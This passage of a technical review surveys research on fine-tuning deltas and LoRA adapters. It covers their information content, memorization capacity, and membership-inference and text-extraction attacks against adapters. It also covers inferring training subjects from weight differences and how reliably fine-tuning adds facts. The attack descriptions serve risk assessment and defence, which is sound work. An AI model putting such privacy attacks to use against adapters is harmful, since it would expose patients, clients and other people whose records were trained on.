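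The same delta compressed much less well when Liu and colleagues approximated it with a low-rank matrix, the form a LoRA adapter takes. At rank 16, the GSM8K score fell to 5.05, well below the base model's. This shows that one failed attempt at compression is weak evidence of how much information a delta contains. It isn't evidence against LoRA, which applies the rank limit throughout training and can therefore find a solution that fits.

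Liu and colleagues began from the intuition that fine-tuning adds less new information than pretraining, and took their results as support. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that one bit per weight is a poor measure of the information fine-tuning adds. SmolLM3 has about 3 × 10⁹ weights, so its one-bit delta would be about a hundred times the size of their largest training set. The base model, the data and the training procedure determine the delta, apart from random choices during training, so the delta can't hold more information about the task than its maker put into the data and the procedure.

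### Bringing out an ability or teaching one

A short program might be enough only because the base model could nearly do the task already. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that helps to separate that case from one in which training teaches something new. Suppose a model trains on n examples in sequence. Before it trains on each one, record how many bits it would take to encode the correct answer using the model's current predictions. Add these up, then subtract what n new answers would cost with the finished model:

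EDL = Σ ℓ(θ_{i−1}; x_i, y_i) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on answer y_i to question x_i for a model trained only on the earlier examples, and L_test is the finished model θ*'s average loss on a new answer. The result, called excess description length (EDL), is the information from the examples that helps with new questions. If the answers are random, EDL is about zero, no matter how thoroughly the model memorises them.

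When a model already has an ability, one example can be enough to bring it out. "What is 2 + 2?" might call for "4", "2 × 2" or a description such as "a simple addition problem", and a single worked example may show the model which is wanted. Teaching arithmetic to a model that can't add would take far more. *Bits That Count* confirms in experiments that bringing out an existing ability requires orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable standard. Donoway and colleagues also report that teaching a model a skill such as multiplication in advance reduced the information needed for a later task that used the skill by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

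The amount of information in a delta depends on the base model as well as the task. If the next public base model has learned the skill in pretraining, a much smaller delta may be enough.

A base model that already has an ability may need only a tiny change to specialize in it. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. At 16 bits each, a hundred weights take up 1,600 bits, which is less than the Python script takes up in most of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' programs.

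The base model's size may matter too. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* found that 29 reasoning examples from DeepSeek R1 were enough to bring out substantial reasoning ability in a 32B version of Qwen2.5. The 1.5B and 7B versions improved only slightly or got worse. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' largest model also had 32 billion weights, while Kimi K2.5, Cursor's base model, has about a trillion, so their figures may overstate how much information today's best open models would need for school mathematics. But all their tasks are public, and school mathematics is much easier than the work that Cursor and Harvey sell. Their experiments give no estimate of how many bits would turn Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2.

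### Short programs can be expensive to find

The lay summary of *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* says its results support the intuition that post-training "does not add much new information". A delta that contains little information isn't necessarily worth little, because the measure counts only the length of the finished program, "not the size of the procedure generating it".

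In the instruction-following experiment, all three models reached their best scores with programs only slightly longer than 1.25 megabytes. But to get the training data, Vergara-Browne and colleagues had an RL-trained version of Olmo3 32B write ten answers to each of about 15,000 prompts. They checked the answers automatically and kept 37,000 correct ones. Someone who copied a finished program would need neither the 150,000 answers nor the model that wrote them.

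In the extreme case of a cryptographic key, 256 bits can be enough to protect something very valuable, because an attacker without the key might have to try up to 2²⁵⁶ possibilities. Normally only one key works, and a near miss gives no hint of where to look next. A fine-tuning delta is generally easier to find, because many different deltas can produce about the same score and training improves a model gradually. Anyone with good examples and a reliable way to score answers therefore has a reasonable chance of finding one.

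How hard it is to find a short delta therefore depends largely on who has the examples and the scores. Wang and colleagues needed only 30 practice problems to find opening tokens that made a base model much better at mathematics. Fin, by contrast, trains on the outcomes of its own customers' conversations. Without those outcomes, a rival might happen to find an equally good delta and have no way to tell that it was better than the others.

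A short description can also take a lot of computation to use. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, argues that discussions of complexity often overlook the work needed to turn a description into a result. The rules of chess are short, and in principle they determine the best move in every position. A chess program can still benefit from a large table of solved endgames, because looking up an answer takes far less work than calculating it. Sunehag calls such stored results work-reducing information. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, find a similar trade-off when compressing text written by language models, where more computation allows a smaller file.

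Task complexity doesn't limit how long a program may run. For an RL-trained model such as Composer 2, a program could in principle contain Cursor's tasks, tests and training code, and repeat the training from the public weights of Kimi K2.5. It would probably be much shorter than a delta with a trillion numbers, but running it would cost about as much as the original training. Sunehag uses the term "acquisition depth" for the least work needed to obtain a system with a required capability. This measure is much closer to replacement cost than a count of bits is.

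The number of bits also doesn't indicate how much harm a leak would do. A list assigning random nine-digit account numbers to 10,000 customers needs about 300,000 bits, or 37 kilobytes, for the numbers alone, and no public base model could help compress them. That is a quarter of the size of the program that brought Olmo3 32B to 78.4% in school mathematics, but a bank would have much more reason to keep the list secret.

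## How much an adapter can store and what it reveals about its training data

An ordinary adapter has more than enough capacity to store the bank's list of account numbers. This capacity matters to anyone who trains on confidential records, because it limits what a leaked adapter could expose. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured it in bits, then tested how much of it two kinds of fine-tuning use.

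### Counting memorized bits

To measure how much an adapter can store, Tan and colleagues trained adapters on random sequences, which no model can predict without having seen them. With ordinary text, a model that predicts a sentence from its training data well may have memorized it or may simply know English. Each random sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen independently at random from the same 2,048. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, a token carries 11 bits and a sequence carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits.

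After training, the model assigns a probability p(x) to a sequence x and needs log₂(1/p(x)) bits to encode it. The number of memorized bits is the saving compared with 704:

m(x) = max(0, 704 − log₂(1/p(x)))

If the model can encode a sequence in 104 bits, for example, the adapter has memorized 600 bits of it. Tan and colleagues added up the memorized bits for the whole training set and repeated the experiment with larger sets until the total levelled off. The largest total is the adapter's capacity. One adapter stored about 620,000 bits from a training set of 1.4 million bits, and only 653,000 from a set of 5.8 million. As a check, they scored random sequences from outside the training set and found close to zero memorized bits.

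The main experiments used a language model with only 2.2 million weights because the training had to run for a long time. Some adapters changed only the attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens. Others changed only the MLP layers, which process each token's representation separately.

| What training could change | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
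| All of the model's weights | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Adapter on both kinds of layer, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Adapter on both kinds of layer, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Adapter on both kinds of layer, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Adapter on MLP layers only, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on attention layers only, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |

At nearly the same size, the MLP adapter stored about 1.5 times as much as the attention adapter. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the MLP adapter stored more than four times as much, although the attention adapter was sensitive to the training settings there and might store more with others. Thinking Machines found that adapters learn tasks better when they include the MLP layers. Including these layers, the usual way to improve an adapter's performance, therefore also gives it more room to store confidential data.

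The base model's knowledge made little difference to how much an adapter could store. When Tan and colleagues let training adjust the overall scale of each network's outputs, an adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on an untrained network with random weights and 2.96 on the pretrained version. For skills, however, a better base model can need a much smaller delta.

For a model with seven billion weights, a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 10 megabytes of incompressible data, enough for about 2.7 million random account numbers like the bank's. This estimate is an extrapolation, because Tan and colleagues tested pretrained models with at most 1.5 billion weights. It may well be too low, since the amount stored in the Qwen models was still rising when training stopped.

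### What SFT stores and RL does not

An adapter trained for a task may use very little of its storage capacity. Tan and colleagues trained 2.2-million-parameter adapters on a small Qwen model with either SFT or GRPO, using the same 2,000 three-digit addition problems. The base model solved 77% of new problems. SFT raised this to 93.5–96.0%, depending on the run, and GRPO raised it to 94.0%.

They then compared how many bits each adapter saved on the training answers and on the answers to new problems. Learning to add saves bits on both, but memorizing saves them only on the training answers. After correcting for a slight difference in difficulty between the two sets, they found that the SFT adapter had stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples, and the GRPO adapter about 57.

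Both numbers are tiny. Even the SFT adapter stored only about a tenth of a bit per example, although at 2 bits per parameter it had room for more than four million bits. A model that can add doesn't need to memorize sums, but it would have to memorize confidential facts such as a client's account number, because no general rule produces them.

To test such facts, Tan and colleagues trained the model to answer questions about invented staff records. Most questions came with the record, so the model only had to read the answer. They also included questions such as "What is the code of user80400?", whose answers appeared only in the training targets. For random two-digit codes, the SFT adapter stored 92% of the information and the GRPO adapter stored none.

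SFT stores the secrets because it directly raises the probability of the correct answer, even if the model would never have produced it. In RL, the model has to produce the answer before the algorithm can reward it. If all eight attempts at a question are wrong, they get the same score, so GRPO has no better attempt to reinforce. During RL training, the model never produced any of the eight-digit identifiers that Tan and colleagues also planted. It made 1,536 attempts at each of the two-digit codes that appeared most often and got at most ten right for any code. Even after training, it gave the correct code a lower probability than random guessing among the two-digit numbers would.

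A company that uses only RL therefore has less reason to worry about private facts in its delta, but RL can still store information. In the addition task, the model often found the right answer, and GRPO could then reinforce all of it. An agent that repeatedly read a confidential file during training and quoted it in successful answers might memorize parts of the file in the same way. A model such as Composer 2, which went through continued pretraining and SFT before RL, could also have stored private facts in those earlier stages.

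### Stored bits and extractable bits

How much an adapter stores differs from how much an outsider can extract from it, as the planted eight-digit identifiers show. Each identifier contains 26.4 bits, and the SFT adapter stored more of an identifier the more often it appeared in the training set. The last column is a rough estimate based on the average number of bits still missing.

| Appearances in the training set | Bits stored, out of 26.4 | Chance that the model gives the right identifier |
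|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

Someone who asks the model for an identifier is very unlikely to get one that appeared only once in the training data, but could get one that appeared 16 times if they know what to ask. Even 4.5 bits of stored information about an identifier, however, make the model about 23 times as likely to produce it as a random guess would be. Someone who already has the identifier may be able to detect that increase and infer that it was in the training data.

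Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training set, and a positive result can do harm by itself. If a clinic trained an adapter only on the records of patients with a particular illness, showing that someone's record was in the training set would reveal their diagnosis.

### Telling which records were in the training set

Ran, He and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA-Leak* that LoRA is vulnerable to membership inference, although some earlier research had suggested it was safe because it trains so few parameters. They trained adapters for Llama-2 7B on medical exam questions, news articles and chatbot conversations. They report each test's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen training record higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5. After three passes through the data, the best test reached 0.775 for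 the medical questions, 0.765 for the news and 0.721 for the conversations. After ten passes, the best results were close to 1.

Public base models make these tests more accurate. Any model assigns some texts a high probability, so a high probability is only weak evidence that a text was in the fine-tuning data. The evidence is stronger if the customized model assigns the text a much higher probability than its base does. On the medical questions, adding this comparison raised the AUC of the best test from 0.689 to 0.775. A thief who has an adapter needs the base model to run it anyway, so the comparison takes almost no extra effort.

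A test can do well on average without being able to identify anyone with confidence. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, therefore measured how many training records a test could find while wrongly flagging only 1% of other records. Their test also compares the customized model with its base. The table shows the percentage of training records their test found for three models fine-tuned on news articles.

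| Model | All weights trained | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million weights) | 82.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | 98.6 | 7.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion weights) | 99.0 | 17.6 |

LoRA leaked far less than full fine-tuning in every case. For the smallest model, the test did barely better than chance. But leakage grew with model size, and companies now customize models much larger than Llama-2 7B. It also depended on the data. On a different news dataset, the same test identified 46.7% of the records used to train a Llama-2 adapter.

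How much an attacker learns also depends on how many candidates there are. Suppose a hospital trained an adapter on 100 patients and an attacker tests 10,000 people, including those 100. With the 46.7% result, the test would correctly flag about 47 patients and wrongly flag about 99 other people, so most of the flags would be wrong. If the attacker had already narrowed the list to 200 people, including the 100 patients, the test would flag the same 47 patients and only about one other person. The attacker also needs a copy of each record to test, which an insurer or a former employee might have but a stranger usually would not.

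Owners can reduce the risk during training. Ran and colleagues found that dropout, which randomly switches off part of the adapter at each training step, lowered the AUC by up to 0.154 with little effect on performance. Their results also depended on which layers had adapters. For the news data, an adapter on all the layers they considered gave an AUC of 0.765, while one on a single type of MLP matrix gave 0.585 and predicted new text almost as well. But an adapter on the other MLP matrices leaked almost as much as the full one, so owners can't rely on simply avoiding the layers with the most capacity.

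### Recovering the text itself

Extraction is harder than membership inference because the attacker doesn't start with the record. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers, had each model write 1,000 passages and checked them for plagiarism from the training data. When every training text appeared 20 times, more than half of a fully fine-tuned model's output paraphrased the training data. They detected almost no plagiarism in models fine-tuned with LoRA, at any model size or number of repetitions.

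The result is encouraging, but the attack was fairly weak. Wang and Li let the models write freely and did not use the weights or ask about particular records. They also describe LoRA as a change to the attention layers, which store less than MLP layers in Tan and colleagues' measurements. Small details of training can also affect memorization. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) reports that joining training examples into long sequences sharply reduced memorization by LoRA, while a setup with 20 passes through the data still produced a substantial amount.

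How much an adapter reveals about its training data seems to depend mostly on what it learned to write. In *From LoRA to Language*, Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried to recover 41 documents containing instructions for particular kinds of work. They trained some adapters to recite the documents, and others to answer requests as the base model would with the document in its prompt, without training them on the document's text. They then used an additional adapter, trained on other documents, to make each customized model write out the instructions.

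This recovered 90% to 93% of the original prose instructions from the larger reciting adapters, but only 1% to 2% from the answering adapters. Yet the answering adapters still gave the model 47% to 58% of the benefit of having the document in its prompt, so a thief could use much of the skill without being able to read the instructions. By contrast, a company that trains directly on its manuals or contracts is training the adapter to produce their wording, though unlike Swadha and colleagues, it would rarely continue until the adapter could recite them perfectly.

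Swadha and colleagues also had an AI agent compare the model's behaviour with and without an adapter, then write instructions for the base model based on the differences. One adapter converted software settings according to arbitrary conventions. With the agent's instructions, the base model's output exactly matched the expected result in 21% of cases, compared with none when the agent had studied an unrelated adapter. The agent's instructions also helped the base model a lot in a household text game, but an agent without the adapter wrote equally good ones from the game's results. Access to the adapter was useful only when its behaviour was hard to guess, which would be true of many private company conventions. Swadha and colleagues warn that a skill should not be considered private just because only the weights were released.

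### Inferring the subject of the training data

An adapter might reveal the subject of its training data, which can be confidential, even if it leaks none of the text. For example, an adapter trained on a law firm's current files might show which company a client plans to buy.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact about baking. The researchers ran each model and its base on ordinary web text and recorded how the internal activations differed. Although the text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, an AI investigator given these differences identified the broad purpose of 30 of the 33 models. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 questions.

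The method works best on unusually uniform training data. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of general text, the investigators could no longer reliably identify the subject. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Companies often mix in general text, so their deltas may reveal less than those of models trained only on uniform data. An adapter for one client or one legal matter would be closer to those models.

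Exact details of the training data are much harder to recover than its subject. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned models to talk about a particular topic only after a message containing a secret three-digit code. They then trained another adapter to make such a model name its topic. On a five-point accuracy scale, its answers averaged 4.76, while guesses based on 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38. When they trained an adapter to report the code instead, it failed on all 100 test models. Their method also required thousands of practice models and did not carry over to models fine-tuned on news stories. The code must still have been stored in the weights in some form, because the models responded to it.

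Other researchers have extracted more general facts about the training. *Diff Mining* (2026) uses changes in the scores a model gives to possible next tokens to characterize what the model has learned. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) predicts an adapter's attributes and performance from its weights, without running the base model. A thief could use such a method to find the good adapters among many stolen ones.

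In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimated the share of each category in a developer's training data. Their average error per category was 4.6 percentage points on BERT, an older and smaller language model, compared with 15.4 for assuming equal shares. They tested only BERT and the smallest GPT-2, and the method needs sample texts from the same source as the training data. The method is still relevant to companies that treat their data mixture as a trade secret.

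A stolen delta may help a thief replace the missing training data. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used the weights of a base model and its fine-tuned version to choose documents similar to the training data from a large public collection. On a news-sorting task, a model trained on the chosen documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly chosen documents and 88% for the expert benchmark. The thief could use such documents to train a successor on a newer base model. This weakens the argument that a thief without the data can't keep up, at least when good public substitutes exist. Hospital records and Fin's customer conversations would have fewer substitutes.

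### Adapters that need secrecy because of their data

After supervised fine-tuning on patients' notes, a hospital's adapter might contain names and identifiers. It can therefore need protection even if it performs no better than its public base model, as was true of most of the medical models that Jeong and colleagues tested.

A failed attack is weak evidence that such an adapter is safe to release. Ilić and colleagues found 46.7% of the training records, while the best earlier test they tried found 15.8%. An owner who relied on the earlier test would have badly underestimated the leak. Owners also can't recall an adapter after publishing it, so attackers can try each new method on it.

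Capacity is a more durable guide, because no attack can extract information that the adapter never stored. But it is rarely reassuring. The smallest adapter in Tan and colleagues' table has 12,288 parameters and stored about 29,000 bits, enough for nearly a thousand random account numbers. This isn't a strict upper limit, because a better training method might fit more into the same adapter. Removing identifiers before training is safer than relying on the adapter's limited capacity to keep them out.

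Keeping the adapter on the company's own servers makes many of these attacks harder. Membership tests need the probability of each token in a chosen text, and Ran and colleagues say commercial services generally don't provide these probabilities in the required form. Minder and colleagues' method needs the internal activations. But if SFT has stored a fact almost completely, such as an account number, a customer who asks the right question might still get it from an ordinary answer without ever seeing the adapter.

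## Whether fine-tuning can add new facts reliably

A model that can reproduce a contract word for word may still fail to answer whether the contract lets the customer cancel early. Whether a model has stored its training text matters for leaks, but a company that trains a model on its documents usually wants the model to use the information in them. The model has to answer questions worded differently from the training text, combine facts, and retain what it learned before. Three papers from 2023 and 2024 gave reasons to doubt that fine-tuning achieves these goals well.

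### New facts and hallucination

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the conjecture that training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to make things up. They used a pretrained version of Google's PaLM 2 and simple questions, such as who founded an organisation. To find out what the model knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, weakly known if the model was right only when its tokens were picked at random, maybe known if its most probable answer was right with only some prompts, and highly known if that answer was right with every prompt.

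They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions about other facts. Since the training sets didn't contain those answers, a drop in accuracy meant the model had become worse at using what it already knew.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its test accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. At that point the unknown facts had barely reduced its accuracy. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and they had reduced its accuracy substantially. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly by models trained on only one kind of fact.

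| Facts in the training set | All questions, at the best point | All questions, after 50 passes | Questions on highly known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 97.5 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 55.8 |

The model trained on unknown facts ended up failing on 44% of the questions that the base model had reliably answered. Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a simple equation to accuracy during training:

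accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown facts that it has learned. Learning an unknown fact therefore lowered accuracy slightly more than learning a known one raised it. The pattern also held for kinds of question absent from the training set.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their facts from pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches them to use those facts more efficiently. This partly supports the superficial alignment hypothesis. But they also note that maybe-known facts made better training examples than highly known ones, so the model was learning more than a style. Replacing the answers the model didn't know with "I don't know" largely prevented the harm from training on them, but a company that did this would no longer be teaching the model new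 facts.

### Early comparisons with retrieval

In *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2023) compared continued pretraining with retrieval. One test had 910 multiple-choice questions about events in the United States between August and November 2023, after the models' training data ended. They either trained each model on Wikipedia text about the events or searched the same text for passages to put in the prompt. They also tried adding ten paraphrases of each passage to the training data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers; guessing would give 25%.

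| Model (7 billion weights) | No new text | Trained on the text | Trained with paraphrases | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 48.1 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 87.5 |
| Llama 2 | 35.3 | 21.9 | 39.2 | 58.5 |
| Orca 2 | 45.6 | 51.1 | 56.6 | 87.6 |

Retrieval far outperformed fine-tuning, and training Llama 2 on the plain text made it less accurate than random guessing. Retrieval also worked better with the base model than with a fine-tuned one.

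The test favoured retrieval because GPT-4 wrote each question from a single passage in the collection, so one successful search was enough. But accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases for all three models, and Ovadia and colleagues suggested that a model must be trained on many phrasings of a new fact before it can use it.

### How much less an adapter learns

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an adapter can learn as much as full fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on code or mathematics, using either a large body of ordinary text or a smaller set of questions with answers. The table shows the best scores, in percent, on a standard test of each subject.

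| Training data | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, up to 20 billion tokens of text | 26.3 | 22.4 |
| Mathematics, up to 20 billion tokens of text | 29.3 | 20.3 |
| Code, 73 million tokens of questions and answers | 49.7 | 49.8 |
| Mathematics, 103 million tokens of questions and answers | 64.2 | 63.4 |

LoRA kept up with full fine-tuning when trained on questions and answers, but not when trained on large bodies of text. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, it did about as well as full fine-tuning did after four billion. LoRA did worse at the lower ranks normally used, even when trained on questions and answers about code. These tests measure skill more than factual knowledge, but continued pretraining on text is also the obvious way to teach a model a company's documents.

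The adapter did less damage to other abilities. After training on code, the fully fine-tuned model averaged 54.5% on three tests of common sense and school science, while the LoRA model averaged 61.7%. After training on mathematics, the two scored almost the same. Biderman and colleagues also found that full fine-tuning produced deltas with 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter, which may explain why adapters fell behind in learning the new material.

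Later work disputes the second half of the paper's title. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning can also forget less at a lower learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and that some version of the fully fine-tuned model then beats LoRA at both learning and remembering. *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off* (2026) reports that adapters often learn less than full fine-tuning and still forget a substantial amount. So an owner can't assume that an adapter will add new knowledge safely just because it is small.

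### Rewriting the documents before training

Since paraphrases helped Ovadia and colleagues' models, one possible remedy is to turn a small collection of documents into a much larger one before training. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) did this with 265 books and articles containing 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the people, places and concepts in a document, then write about how each pair or group of three is related in that document. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as in the originals.

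Llama 3 8B was further pretrained on text that GPT-4 had generated from the documents using EntiGraph. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, answered without seeing the documents, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. GPT-4 scored only 51.3% without the documents, so the smaller model probably learned from the documents and not just from what GPT-4 already knew. Training on the original documents alone made the model slightly worse than its base, and training on simple paraphrases helped much less than training on EntiGraph's text.

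Yang and colleagues explain why rewriting can help even though it adds no information. Suppose one passage of a contract says that Acme owns Birch, and another says that Birch leases a warehouse. A model trained on the two sentences may learn both and still not connect Acme with the warehouse. A generated text about Acme and the warehouse states the connection outright, so the model can learn it directly. In their mathematical model, the share of connections that the trained model knows after t generated texts is roughly

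p + C(1 − Σ μ(k)(1 − a_k)^t)

The documents state a share p of the connections directly, and rewriting can eventually add a further share C. Of these added connections, a fraction μ(k) has a chance a_k of appearing in any one generated text. Connections that are easy to reach appear early and the others take much longer, so later texts add fewer new ones. Rewriting adds only connections that a reader could work out from the documents.

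*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a model proposes study strategies for each document, such as making a timeline, self-quizzing or drawing an analogy, and then writes training text using each one. The researchers generated about four billion words with this method and with each of two simpler ones, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on SimpleWikiQA, a set of obscure questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, and FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' financial filings.

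| Training text | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, finding information | FinanceBench, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| None, but right document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

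On SimpleWikiQA, Active Reading did nearly as well as putting the right document in the prompt. This is strong evidence that fine-tuning can make a large number of facts usable. But Wikipedia was already in the base model's training data, so some of the gain may have come from reinforcing facts the model had partly learned. On FinanceBench, where many questions also require calculation or reasoning, putting the document in the prompt still worked much better. A larger public model, Llama 3.1 70B, scored 57.4% on all the FinanceBench questions with the right document in its prompt, more than twice what Active Reading achieved with the small model.

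When Lin and colleagues added up to 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, the model's accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. They recovered it by raising the learning rate 30-fold and mixing in much more general text, which made the process more like pretraining than ordinary fine-tuning. To cover all of Wikipedia, they generated a trillion tokens.

### How many facts an adapter can take

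EntiGraph and Active Reading trained whole models. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) instead used a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible rank, to try to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct between one and 3,000 new facts. The model learned sets of up to 500 facts almost perfectly and 98% of the set of 3,000, so even a very small adapter had enough capacity for them.

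The side effects were serious and appeared well before the adapter was full. After learning ten new facts, the model could no longer answer correctly, with any prompt, on 409 of the 2,732 facts it had always got right. After 100 new facts the number was 314, and after 500, mixed with 500 familiar ones, it was 802. The original model declined to answer about 15% of questions, but after learning ten facts it never declined. It also answered "Alençon", a town in France, 9,393 times in about 210,000 answers.

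Fine-tuning on new facts harmed the model, however few there were. By some measures, ten facts did more damage than 100, probably because the model saw the same few answers repeatedly. Adding familiar facts or paraphrases helped with some problems and worsened others. For example, ten paraphrases per fact made the model more truthful on one benchmark but lowered its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU.

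Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *How LoRA Remembers?*, looked more closely at exact recall. They trained adapters of different ranks on texts of different lengths and measured how far training reduced the loss, which is lower when the model gives the right tokens a higher probability. The reduction closely followed

ΔL = C · r^α · ℓ^(−β) + b

where r is the rank, ℓ is the length of the text, and the other letters are constants fitted to each model and type of text, with C, α and β all positive. A higher rank improves memorization and a longer text makes it harder, both at a predictable rate.

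However, a low average loss does not guarantee that the model can reproduce the text. Suppose a model is 99% sure of each of the first eleven digits of an account number, but gives the correct twelfth digit a probability of 40% and a wrong one 45%. The average loss is low, yet a model that always picks the most probable token will get the number wrong every time. In a long text, one such error can also lead to errors in everything after it. A correct token with a probability above 50% will always be picked, since no other token can be more probable.

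With ordinary supervised fine-tuning, a rank-8 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B recalled 28.0% of the entries in a phone book exactly, and a rank-64 adapter recalled 59.3%. When Xu and colleagues concentrated the training on tokens the model was still getting wrong, the rank-64 adapter recalled every entry, so much of the shortfall came from the training method rather than the adapter's limited capacity.

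In the same paper, Xu and colleagues also show that a model can memorize examples without learning the rule behind them. They trained Qwen3-8B on 500 examples of the rule 3x + 5y + 7, each giving the two numbers and the result. With a rank-16 adapter, the model got every training example right but only 41% of new ones. Their modified training raised accuracy on new examples to 54%, which is still poor for such a simple rule.

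### Private documents in the weights or in the prompt

A more recent comparison used documents that were unlikely to be in the model's training data. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B questions about five collections, including fictional patient records and companies' earnings reports. They trained a separate adapter for each document, using generated questions and the answers the model gave with the document in its prompt. The adapter thus learned to give those answers without the document.

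They also tested cartridges, which are small trained files that stand in for a document. The model uses a cartridge much as it would use text in its prompt, and its weights do not change. The table shows scores out of 100 with the relevant document already identified.

| Where the document is | Patient records | Earnings reports | Average of five collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 37.5 | 2.9 | 24.9 |
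| In the prompt | 87.4 | 66.8 | 73.6 |
| In a cartridge | 81.1 | 62.7 | 70.6 |
| In a LoRA adapter | 75.3 | 49.0 | 64.5 |
| In the model's weights, by full fine-tuning | 69.0 | 41.6 | 59.8 |

The adapters provided about four-fifths of the benefit of having the document in the prompt. Unlike full fine-tuning, they also left the model's mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact. This seems to contradict Pletenev and colleagues, but they used a learning rate ten times higher and trained on bare questions and answers. An adapter can evidently learn new facts without much damage if the learning rate is low and the examples are varied.

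The adapters failed when the system had to search for the right document. When it retrieved several documents and averaged their adapters, the facts interfered with each other, and accuracy on earnings reports fell from 34.5% with one retrieved document to 4.9% with three. A single adapter trained on all the reports together got 13.0%. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that small adapters store knowledge most efficiently and suggests dividing it among many of them, but these results show that the adapters are hard to combine. Cartridges did not have this problem, and their score on patient records rose from 70.8 with one retrieved document to 83.2 with ten.

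Rakotonirina and colleagues generated only 20 questions for each part of a document, far less text than EntiGraph or Active Reading would produce. More training text might have helped the shared adapter. They also tested no model larger than 12 billion weights, so the gap could differ for the models that companies like Cursor and Harvey customize.

### Cost, updates and permissions

Once trained, adapters need the least computation per question, because the model reads only the question. If the document is in the prompt, the model must also read it each time someone asks, which adds about 1,000 tokens for an earnings report or 11,700 for a patient record, unless the software has saved the result of an earlier reading. But training takes a lot of computation in advance. EntiGraph's 455 million tokens are as many as the model would read in answering nearly 39,000 questions about patient records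 of that length, and generating a token or training on one takes more computation than reading one. For most collections, training would therefore save computation only if people asked a great many questions about documents that seldom changed.

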